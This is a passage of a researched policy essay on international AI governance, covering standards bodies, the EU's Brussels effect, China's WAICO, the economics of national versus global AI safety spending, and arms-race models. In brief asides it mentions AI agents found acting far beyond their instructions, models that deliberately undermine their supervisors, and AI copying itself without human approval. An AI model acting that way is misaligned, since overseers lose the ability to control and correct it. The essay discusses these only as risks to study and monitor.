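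The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a similar process, but their standards can have more legal force. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, concentrates on the organisation's own objectives and risks. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights, so the European committee has been drafting a separate standard for quality management.

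Countries that help draft technical standards early can save their companies money. Suppose British and South Korean companies test agents in different ways, and 200 companies in each country would each have to spend £50,000 to switch to the other method. The country whose method becomes the standard saves its companies £10 million. Sending five engineers to the working group for three years, at £150,000 a year each, costs £2.25 million. That is worth paying if it raises the country's chance of success by more than 22.5 percentage points. Even if the other method is chosen, companies that followed the drafting can prepare before the standard is published.

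Evidence from other industries supports this. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies to study who influences international product standards. They argued that European companies had an advantage over American ones because Europe's standards bodies were better coordinated, so companies received information sooner and their views reached the international committees. There seems to be no comparable measurement for AI standards yet.

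International standards can matter even where no law requires them. Members of the World Trade Organization generally have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards if suitable ones exist. But a standard makes AI safer only if its requirements do. For example, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

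### The Brussels effect

The EU can also influence foreign companies by regulating what they sell in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulated target that cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make in several versions. Companies may then follow EU rules everywhere, and may ask their own governments to adopt similar laws so that domestic competitors face the same costs.

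For AI, the last condition is often the hardest to meet. Suppose a developer would lose £4 million a year by applying an EU rule to its customers elsewhere. It will apply the rule worldwide if a separate European version would cost £6 million a year, but will limit the change to Europe if that version would cost only £1 million a year.

The cost of making a separate version for one region depends on what the rule requires. A rule about which data developers may use in training affects the model itself, and training another frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Labelling AI-generated images in only one region is much easier. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how companies train and test models than for rules about what users see.

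Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the AI Act would affect products outside Europe. The best evidence so far is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assessing severe risks, including loss of control. Users in Brazil also benefit from those assessments if they use the same model. However, the three companies that agreed already had safety policies that overlapped with the code, so it is hard to know how much difference it made.

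South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on high-stakes systems. South Korea may have copied the EU, or both may have responded to the same problem in the same way. The South Korean law is already in force, while the EU has postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems, which gives other governments less reason to copy them.

Companies can also respond to strict rules by withholding products from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which process both images and text, there because of regulatory uncertainty. That dispute was largely about data protection, but a developer could do the same over safety rules. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu raise a different objection in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024). The AI Act relies heavily on the methods of product-safety law, which they think are poorly suited to protecting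 rights. Countries that copied the Act could spread its weaknesses too.

### American, Chinese and European efforts

The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards and the strength of its companies. In 2023, NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In February 2026, its testing centre, CAISI, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how an agent proves its identity. The initiative is meant to be led by industry, and one of its aims is American leadership in international standards bodies. The government has also formed Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure AI supply chains, such as those for chips.

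China has created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported.

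By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). None of the original 29 signatories belonged to the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies, according to The Business Times' opinion article *Waico*. Without the United States, WAICO cannot set limits that cover most of the leading developers, but it may still greatly affect which AI systems poorer countries buy and whose standards they use.

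WAICO's members also want more from it than safety. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics but also called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They criticised technological restrictions and the American and Israeli use of military AI. A country under sanctions may value access to Chinese technology more than any safety rule.

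The EU has the most detailed law of the three, and the other two are competing to recruit it. After the EU joined Pax Silica, China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a report relayed by Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Countries do not always have to choose a side. Brazil and Indonesia endorsed the texts at Bletchley and New Delhi and also helped found WAICO, so they can take training from China and testing tools from the summit countries.

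UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. A second forum can include countries that the first one neglected. But if the forums develop different tests, a company may have to run both tests, and a small country may lack the staff to take part in either forum. The United States and China have also agreed to talk directly, which suggests that neither expects its own group to be enough.

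### When states compete to lead

Every country can benefit from a published test, but one country can move up in a ranking only if another moves down. If Britain and France both double their safety work, both may be safer without either moving ahead of the other.

A simple model of a contest shows what this can do to spending. Suppose two states compete for influence worth 100 units in total, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined effort. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first gains:

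100 × x / (x + y) − x

Each does best by spending 25 units if the other does the same. Each then gets half the influence, worth 50 units, and has 25 left after subtracting what it spent. If they had agreed to spend only a token amount, each would still have had half the influence and kept almost all of its 50 units. By competing, they spend 50 units between them without changing who leads.

The rivalry benefited all other countries if both states spent their 25 units on better tests and published them, but almost none if they spent the money on competing conferences. A state that cares only about leadership will choose whichever option buys more influence for the money, and an announcement usually costs less than a laboratory.

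The danger is that governments can be rewarded for promises alone. In Seoul, ministers got credit for promising work on risk thresholds, and when the Paris summit produced none, no country faced visible consequences. Agreed thresholds would have been a burden because a government might have had to stop one of its own companies from releasing a model.

It is harder to gain influence through expertise without doing safety work, since a developer will soon notice if a government's testers have nothing useful to tell it. Standards committees also give engineers a reason to share their methods, because others can't adopt a standard they haven't seen. But a government can publish a test without sharing what it learns from running it. Britain can let every country use Inspect while keeping its most experienced testers, its early access to models and its most sensitive results to itself.

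## Which national safety measures also lower global risk

When a government spends money on an AI safety measure, people in other countries may become safer, be unaffected or face more danger. Much depends on whether the measure removes a danger or only keeps it away from the government's own citizens.

### Effects on other countries

Most measures can have more than one of these effects, depending on how a government uses them.

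| Measure | Helps other countries if | Does little for them if | Harms them if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military testing | It prevents accidental attacks | It only reduces friendly fire | It makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed |
| Network hardening | It fixes software that they also use | It protects only domestic systems | Attackers turn to them instead |
| Model safeguards | Attackers have no similar model to switch to | Attackers can easily switch | They block foreign defenders too |
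| DNA screening | Most suppliers worldwide also screen | Dangerous buyers can go elsewhere | It delays legitimate research abroad |
| Alignment research | Developers everywhere can use the results | The government keeps the results secret | It speeds up work on dangerous models |
| Security of model weights | It stops thieves from getting a copy and removing its safeguards | Similar models are free to download | The owner uses the protected model against them |
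| Verification of agreements | Rivals can prove that they are keeping their promises | There is no agreement to verify | A state uses inspections to spy |

Network hardening usually does little for other countries, while model safeguards and DNA screening usually help them. Alignment research is harder to classify because it can also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This method made models better behaved but also improved their performance.

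A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. A government has a strong national interest in protecting them, since a thief could hand a domestic company's technology to a rival. Protecting them also benefits anyone the thief might have attacked with the model.

This protection is worth much less if another developer releases the weights of a similar model. The largest open-weight models still take expertise and a lot of computing power to run and modify, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release in one country can therefore weaken safeguards that a developer in another country paid for.

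Verification has the smallest private benefit of the seven measures because a state gains little from being able to check an agreement until other states join it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one exception, since a state could use audits whose results outsiders can verify to convince others that its AI systems work as claimed.

### Three measures competing for money

In this invented example, a government chooses between the three measures below, each of which costs 5 units. The worldwide benefit is in addition to the private benefit. The government counts 30% of the worldwide benefit, because some of it reaches its own citizens and because it cares somewhat about people elsewhere.

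| Measure | Private benefit | Worldwide benefit | Value if the state counts 30% | Value if it counts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening government networks | 9 | 1 | 9.3 | 10 |
| Testing models for hacking ability | 5 | 4 | 6.2 | 9 |
| Research on keeping control of advanced AI | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 10 |

All three measures are worth more than they cost, but the government funds only the hardening and the testing. It values the control research at 3.7 units, less than the 5 it would have to pay. The research is as valuable overall as the hardening, but most of its benefit goes to people whose gains the government largely ignores.

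If the government counts a share *s* of the worldwide benefit, it values the control research at 1 + 9*s*. This reaches 5, the threshold for accepting the research, when *s* is about 44%. Near that threshold, a small change in *s* can change the decision. For example, a government that moves from 40% to 50% would accept research it had rejected. Further away, a small change has no effect. The other two measures don't depend on *s*. A government that counts none of the worldwide benefit would still fund the hardening and just break even on the testing.

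A limited budget makes the problem worse. If the government has only 10 units to spend, it can fund only two measures. It prefers the control research to the testing only if 1 + 9*s* is greater than 5 + 4*s*, which means *s* must be above 80%. A government that counts half of the worldwide benefit would therefore consider the control research worth its cost and still not fund it.

The government may also fund measures that leave the world worse off. Suppose one costs 5 and gives the state a benefit of 9, but does 6 units of harm abroad. If the government counts 30% of that harm, it values the measure at 7.2 and funds it, although the total benefit is 3, less than the cost.

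### When a country can shield itself

Adopting one measure can make another less attractive, although the example treats them as independent. Suppose a government expects an AI-enabled cyber attack to do £100 billion of damage at home, with a 2% chance each year. An international programme that halves this chance would save it an average of £1 billion a year. If the government first builds backup systems that would cut the damage to £20 billion, the programme saves it only £200 million a year. If its share of the cost is £500 million a year, it now has a reason to drop out, even though the programme is still as valuable to countries without backups.

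Economists call lowering the chance of a loss "self-protection" and lowering its size "self-insurance." The terms come from a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker about individuals. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire 2008) applies them to whole countries, using the example of an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer (self-protection) or stockpile food to make them less harmful (self-insurance). The island floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with 6-foot dikes, and every 11 years with 15-foot dikes.

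Suppose each flood destroys 660 tonnes of food, and the island stores enough to eat equally well in wet and dry years. If it floods every other year, the island loses an average of 330 tonnes a year. The 6-foot dikes reduce this to 110 tonnes, and the 15-foot dikes to 60. With dikes, the island therefore has to set aside much less food in each dry year.

Ihori and McGuire show that a government can miss this saving if separate departments manage the dikes and the food. The dike department looks at how much worse off people are in a flood year. The stockpile leaves them no worse off, so in this simplified case, where storing food has no extra costs, the department builds no dikes. It ignores the 220 tonnes a year that the 6-foot dikes would save, because that saving appears in the food department's budget. The published version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*,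 attributes the mistake to "myopic bureaucracies".

Something similar could happen if a health ministry buys emergency medicines while a technology ministry pays for DNA screening. Screening would make outbreaks rarer, so the medicines would last longer, but the technology ministry would get no credit for that. A government could avoid the mistake by having one office compare the two budgets, though this would not make the government count the benefits to foreigners.

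Measures that protect one country do not necessarily protect others. A firewall makes a blackout in Britain less likely, but it leaves other countries just as exposed and does not reduce the number of people trying to cause blackouts. To lower the risk for everyone, a government has to reduce the threat at its source, for example by making an AI model harder to misuse.

Some evidence suggests that governments spend less on security when they expect less damage from threats. *International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (Ihori, McGuire and Nakagawa, 2013) argues that NATO members cut their spending in the 1990s because the collapse of the Soviet Union had reduced the damage they feared. The paper's numerical simulations show that this explanation is possible but do not rule out others.

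Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of private protection more directly in a laboratory experiment with 50 groups of four people, reported in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*. In every round, each person received some units and lost whatever they had not spent unless they avoided a threat. A group could protect all its members by contributing 180 units in total. In some rounds, people could also buy protection for themselves alone.

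When joint protection was the only option, 78% of groups achieved it. Cooperation declined as private protection got cheaper. At the lowest price, 45 units, no group whose members had equal resources achieved joint protection, and 93% of the members of these groups bought private protection. This wasted nothing, because four people paying 45 units each spend 180 units, the same as joint protection cost.

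The results were worse in groups where two members had 120 units and two had 60. The richer members often contributed nothing to joint protection, and the poorer ones, who could not fund it alone, were the most likely to lose everything. Countries with their own vaccine factories and cyber defence agencies are in a similar position to the richer members. But private protection always worked in the experiment, whereas no country can buy complete protection from a pandemic or from losing control of advanced AI, so the substitution effect should be weaker for those dangers if governments recognise the limits of their defences.

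### Does protection move attacks elsewhere?

Displacement happens when attackers respond to better defences by choosing another target or method. It can lead countries to spend too much on protecting themselves. Suppose two countries each expect 6 units of damage from the same attackers, and each can spend 4 on defences that divert all the attacks to the other. If only one does, it spends 4 to avoid losing 6, and the other loses 12. The other country is then better off defending itself too. The attacks are split evenly again, so each country loses 6 in damage and has spent 4 on defences. Its total loss is 10, compared with 6 if neither had built any.

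This is an extreme case, since real defences also stop some attacks altogether. Pursuing the attackers has the opposite problem, because it makes both countries safer, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other.

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from terrorism. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988. Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Terrorists seized fortified embassies less often, but assassinations increased.

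Other researchers have questioned how general this is. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews research on crime prevention, reports that tighter airport security led to about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time. When the reviewers counted hijackings and other attacks together, they found no statistically significant change. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) found mixed effects among groups that had attacked aircraft before airports installed metal detectors. Some kinds of attack that the detectors were not meant to stop also declined, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

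These studies are about changes in the method of attack, but for global risk it matters more whether attacks move to other countries. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018), Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall tested whether tighter security in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led terrorists to attack American targets abroad instead. Using data from 1994 to 2013, they found that attacks on American targets fell in the United States and abroad. They suggest that most groups hostile to the United States were busy with local conflicts and that few could operate far from home.

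However, the study counted only attacks on American targets, so it could not show whether terrorists attacked other nationalities instead. The United States also went to war against al-Qaeda in the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of better security. Distance also does less to stop hackers from switching targets, because they can move from a British hospital to a Canadian one without leaving home.

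There is evidence that attackers move between AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to use several models, including a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report in which accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement planned influence campaigns, and related work continued with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help.

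These cases do not show how much harm a safeguard displaces, because OpenAI sees mainly what happens on its own service, and a report about continuing campaigns would not include people who gave up after a refusal. Protecting one country could plausibly send AI-enabled attacks to another, but this has not been demonstrated. To test it, researchers would need to compare attacks on countries with and without a new defence, before and after its introduction.

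### How national work can make global work cheaper

National safety spending can also make it easier to reduce global risk, because much of the cost of safety work is training staff and building laboratories, which other safety projects can then use. Suppose the government in the three-measure example already has a team that tests models for hacking ability, and that team's computers and methods reduce the additional cost of the control research from 5 units to 3. The government will then fund the research, because it values the research at 3.7 units even though it still counts only 30% of the worldwide benefit.

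Testing is probably the national safety measure that most often lowers global risk too. The skills needed to measure how well a model hacks overlap with those needed to find out whether it will evade human oversight. In both cases, testers build a realistic environment, give the model tools and record what it does. While testing its AI agents' hacking ability, AISI incidentally learned that they could act far beyond their instructions.

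Monitoring software could also improve national safety and lower global risk. Bucknall and colleagues want better ways to evaluate the systems that supervise AI models, including evaluations for cyber attacks, biological hazards and models that deliberately undermine their supervisors. A bank and a frontier developer both need to know whether such a system will detect an agent breaking its rules.

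Other countries can reuse these methods too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test using Britain's Inspect software and Moonshot, a testing tool from Singapore. A government with few specialists can start from these tools instead of writing its own.

This sharing has limits. A technician who replaces old routers in a hospital learns little about aligning advanced models, so network hardening should make global safety work only slightly cheaper. Urgent checks of government software could also take a testing team's time away from work on loss of control, as deepfake complaints could at the EU's AI Office, unless the government reserves time for that work.

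### What rivals could safely share

Sharing is harder between the United States and China than between Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues consider four areas of AI safety work and identify four risks of working with a rival. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

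| Area | Example | Main risk | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance | Develop the methods openly and pay people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state shapes the rules to favour its own companies | Write down knowledge that both sides already have |
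| Infrastructure | Building a joint computing cluster | A rival uses it to develop harmful AI | Share testing software instead of computers |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous skills | The tests reveal secrets or show a rival how to get more out of its own models | Test for false or biased answers instead |

They consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim that one side has already made. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, worked this way. Aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

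A state may also give safety technology to a rival because the state benefits when the rival has it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, and early versions of the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

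AI may offer fewer such opportunities because safety and capability research overlap. Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, if it reveals no sensitive information. They do not assess alignment research separately, although it includes some of the work that could help other countries most.

Their ranking covers the risks of cooperation but not how much good it would do. The two easier areas, protocols and verification, have limited benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. Methods for verifying how developers use computing power are still at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models. Sharing tests for dangerous skills is riskier, but they may reveal more about whether a rival's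 model threatens the world.

Rivals could agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret, as countries already do with encryption. Each would benefit if the other's models were harder for criminals to steal. However, an intelligence agency that hopes to steal a rival's models would have a reason to oppose the agreement.

Rivals may find the risks of open-weight models easier to discuss, since studying a model that anyone can download doesn't require them to reveal secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists managing these risks as one of the areas of mutual interest mentioned earlier, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. It recommends making models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, and testing what a model can do after someone has tried to retrain it that way. American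 and Chinese researchers could do some of this work without a government agreement. They already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues note, although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author.

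## Whether a state's own stake in avoiding catastrophe is enough

In the three-measure example, the government turned down research on keeping control of advanced AI because most of the benefit went to people abroad. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill that government's citizens. A large country might therefore have enough at stake to pay for prevention without help from others, even if it counted only the benefit to its own people.

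### Privileged groups

The economist Mancur Olson, who co-wrote the 1966 study of NATO described earlier, called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it without help (*The Logic of Collective Action*, 1965). In the ten-country example, no country paid 3 units for a measure that returned only 1. If one of the ten were much larger and gained 4 units, it would pay for the measure itself, even without any private benefit, because its part of the shared benefit would exceed the cost.

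Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could play this role in AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that great powers acting without coordination could fuel a race, which would undo some of the benefit. Even a privileged group may get too little of the shared good, because the large member ignores the other members' gains.

### The value of a small cut in risk

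American agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure for 2025.

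Now suppose a programme cuts the chance of everyone's death by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. For a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, that saves:

340,000,000 × 0.0001 = 34,000 expected lives

"Expected" lives saved are an average over what might happen. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the programme makes no difference, and in one it saves everybody. The expected lives saved are worth $442 billion at $13 million each, or about $483 billion at the official $14.2 million.

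| Cut in the chance of everyone's death | Expected American lives saved | Value at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $483 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | $4.8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $48 million |

A $10 billion research programme would pay for itself by cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 2 in a million, counting only American lives. In Singapore, which has 6 million people, a cut of 1 in 10,000 would save 600 expected lives, worth $8.5 billion at the American value per life. If a programme that achieved this larger cut cost $50 billion, it would still be worth funding alone for the United States but not for Singapore. Only a few countries are big enough to make the group "privileged", meaning that at least one member would gain enough to fund the programme alone.

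### Shulman and Thornley's case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue in detail that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophe even if future people do not matter at all. They are replying to longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

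Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They multiply that cut by 5/9, the minimum share of the world's population that the catastrophe would kill, and by 330 million Americans, to get about 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Treating all of it as arriving at the end of the ten years and discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

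However, AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the spending. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, where the argument is also strongest. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Governments can judge this benefit from past pandemics, but they have no past AI catastrophe to learn from.

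Shulman and Thornley also show that self-interest doesn't justify a state funding every worthwhile measure alone. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on their cautious figures, but worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill.

### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones asked how much of its income a country should spend on the risk from AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. His main case assumes that:

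- the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything
- spending can remove at most half of it
- spending one full year of GDP would remove half of that removable part
- a life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

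These shares look too high by Jones's own figures. He values removing the whole 1% risk at about 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, and in the model it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about 0.4 years. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count only one of the ten years of spending. If all ten are counted, the first dollar returns only about 40 cents in the main case, so the best amount to spend is zero. If the risk is 5% and everything else stays the same, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones repeats in the published chapter that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases, but that seems to require a higher risk or more effective spending than his main case assumes.

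A result of zero in this model does not rule out smaller programmes. Jones assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would reduce it by a tenth of a point, which makes each dollar nearly 30 times as effective, although their spending covers three kinds of risk. The first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem could plausibly do much more good per dollar than a very large programme does on average, so self-interest is a better argument for spending billions than for spending trillions.

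### Nobody can measure the reduction

Shulman and Thornley estimated, partly from a figure for 2020, that spending on catastrophic risk from AI was below $100 million a year. By their argument, the United States should have been spending far more, even if it considered only its own interests. It may have spent less partly because officials have little evidence of what the money would achieve.

A transport department can count crashes before and after it installs a barrier. For AI catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley instead ask readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit what we know today, and claim that their proposed measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they don't derive it from data. An official can't distinguish a programme that lowers the risk by 1 in a million, a reduction worth $4.8 billion,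 from one that does nothing, and the people most confident of a large reduction will often be those seeking the funding. A programme might even raise the risk if its research speeds up work on dangerous models.

Governments can also set such calculations aside. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. It said the estimates were too uncertain, but that it would still consider the health effects. The agency had previously estimated that cleaning up fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year, according to WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*. A former EPA official told the broadcaster that the law requires the agency to consider costs and benefits but doesn't specify how. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for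 valuing health risks, warned that abandoning such estimates would undermine the case for all health and safety rules (Carrier Management (2026)). A government could easily drop an estimate about AI as too uncertain, since the EPA did this with air pollution even though decades of medical research support its link to death.

### Short terms and expert disagreement

Even a president who accepted the estimates might not act on them. At 1.85% a decade, the chance of a global catastrophe during a four-year term is about 0.7%, so a president who did nothing would almost certainly leave office without one, whereas the costs of prevention would appear in this year's budget. Shulman and Thornley accept that politicians have little incentive to push for prevention, since few voters know about the risks. They hope committed campaigners can change this by raising public awareness.

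Experts also disagree about how large the risk is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, have dismissed the danger altogether.

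Much of this disagreement matters less to the calculation than it may seem. Even on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 129,000 expected American lives, worth $1.8 trillion before discounting. But an official who puts the whole risk at 1 in 10 million would pay no more than about $480 million to eliminate it. Governments may also choose advisers whose estimates suit the policy they already prefer.

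### When a rival keeps going

Both calculations assume that a government can lower the risk. That is more plausible for research than for restraint, because slowing down one country's AI industry may leave the danger unchanged if another country goes ahead. The Pentagon's case for speed rests partly on the fear of falling behind.

Suppose a state values winning the race to advanced AI at 100 and a catastrophe at 0, and its rival is certain to race. If the state races too, each side has an even chance of winning, but there is a 30% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, the rival wins unless there is a catastrophe.

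| Value to the state if the rival wins | Risk of catastrophe if the state holds back | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 63 | 72 |
| 80 | 30% | 63 | 56 |
| 20 | 10% | 42 | 18 |

The state fears catastrophe equally in every row, but it holds back only in the first. In the second, restraint would give up the chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the third, restraint would cut the risk by two-thirds, but the state races anyway because it sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as catastrophe.

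The third row can be a prisoner's dilemma. If both states held back, the risk might fall to 5% while each kept an even chance of winning. Holding back together would then be worth 57 to each, compared with 42 if both raced. But a state that raced while the other held back could get 90.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing worsens several dangers, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that a state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. The last point matters because the table treats the rival's choice as fixed. If the rival would slow down when the state does, the state's choice is between 57 and 42.

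### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competing teams would cut safety. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds advanced AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

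A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

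(*s* × *e*) / μ = 1 / *n*

This gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

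More information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn everyone's skill, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what others do or make deals with them.

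*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise should make winning less valuable and so reduce the temptation to cut safety, although it would have less effect on states that want military power.

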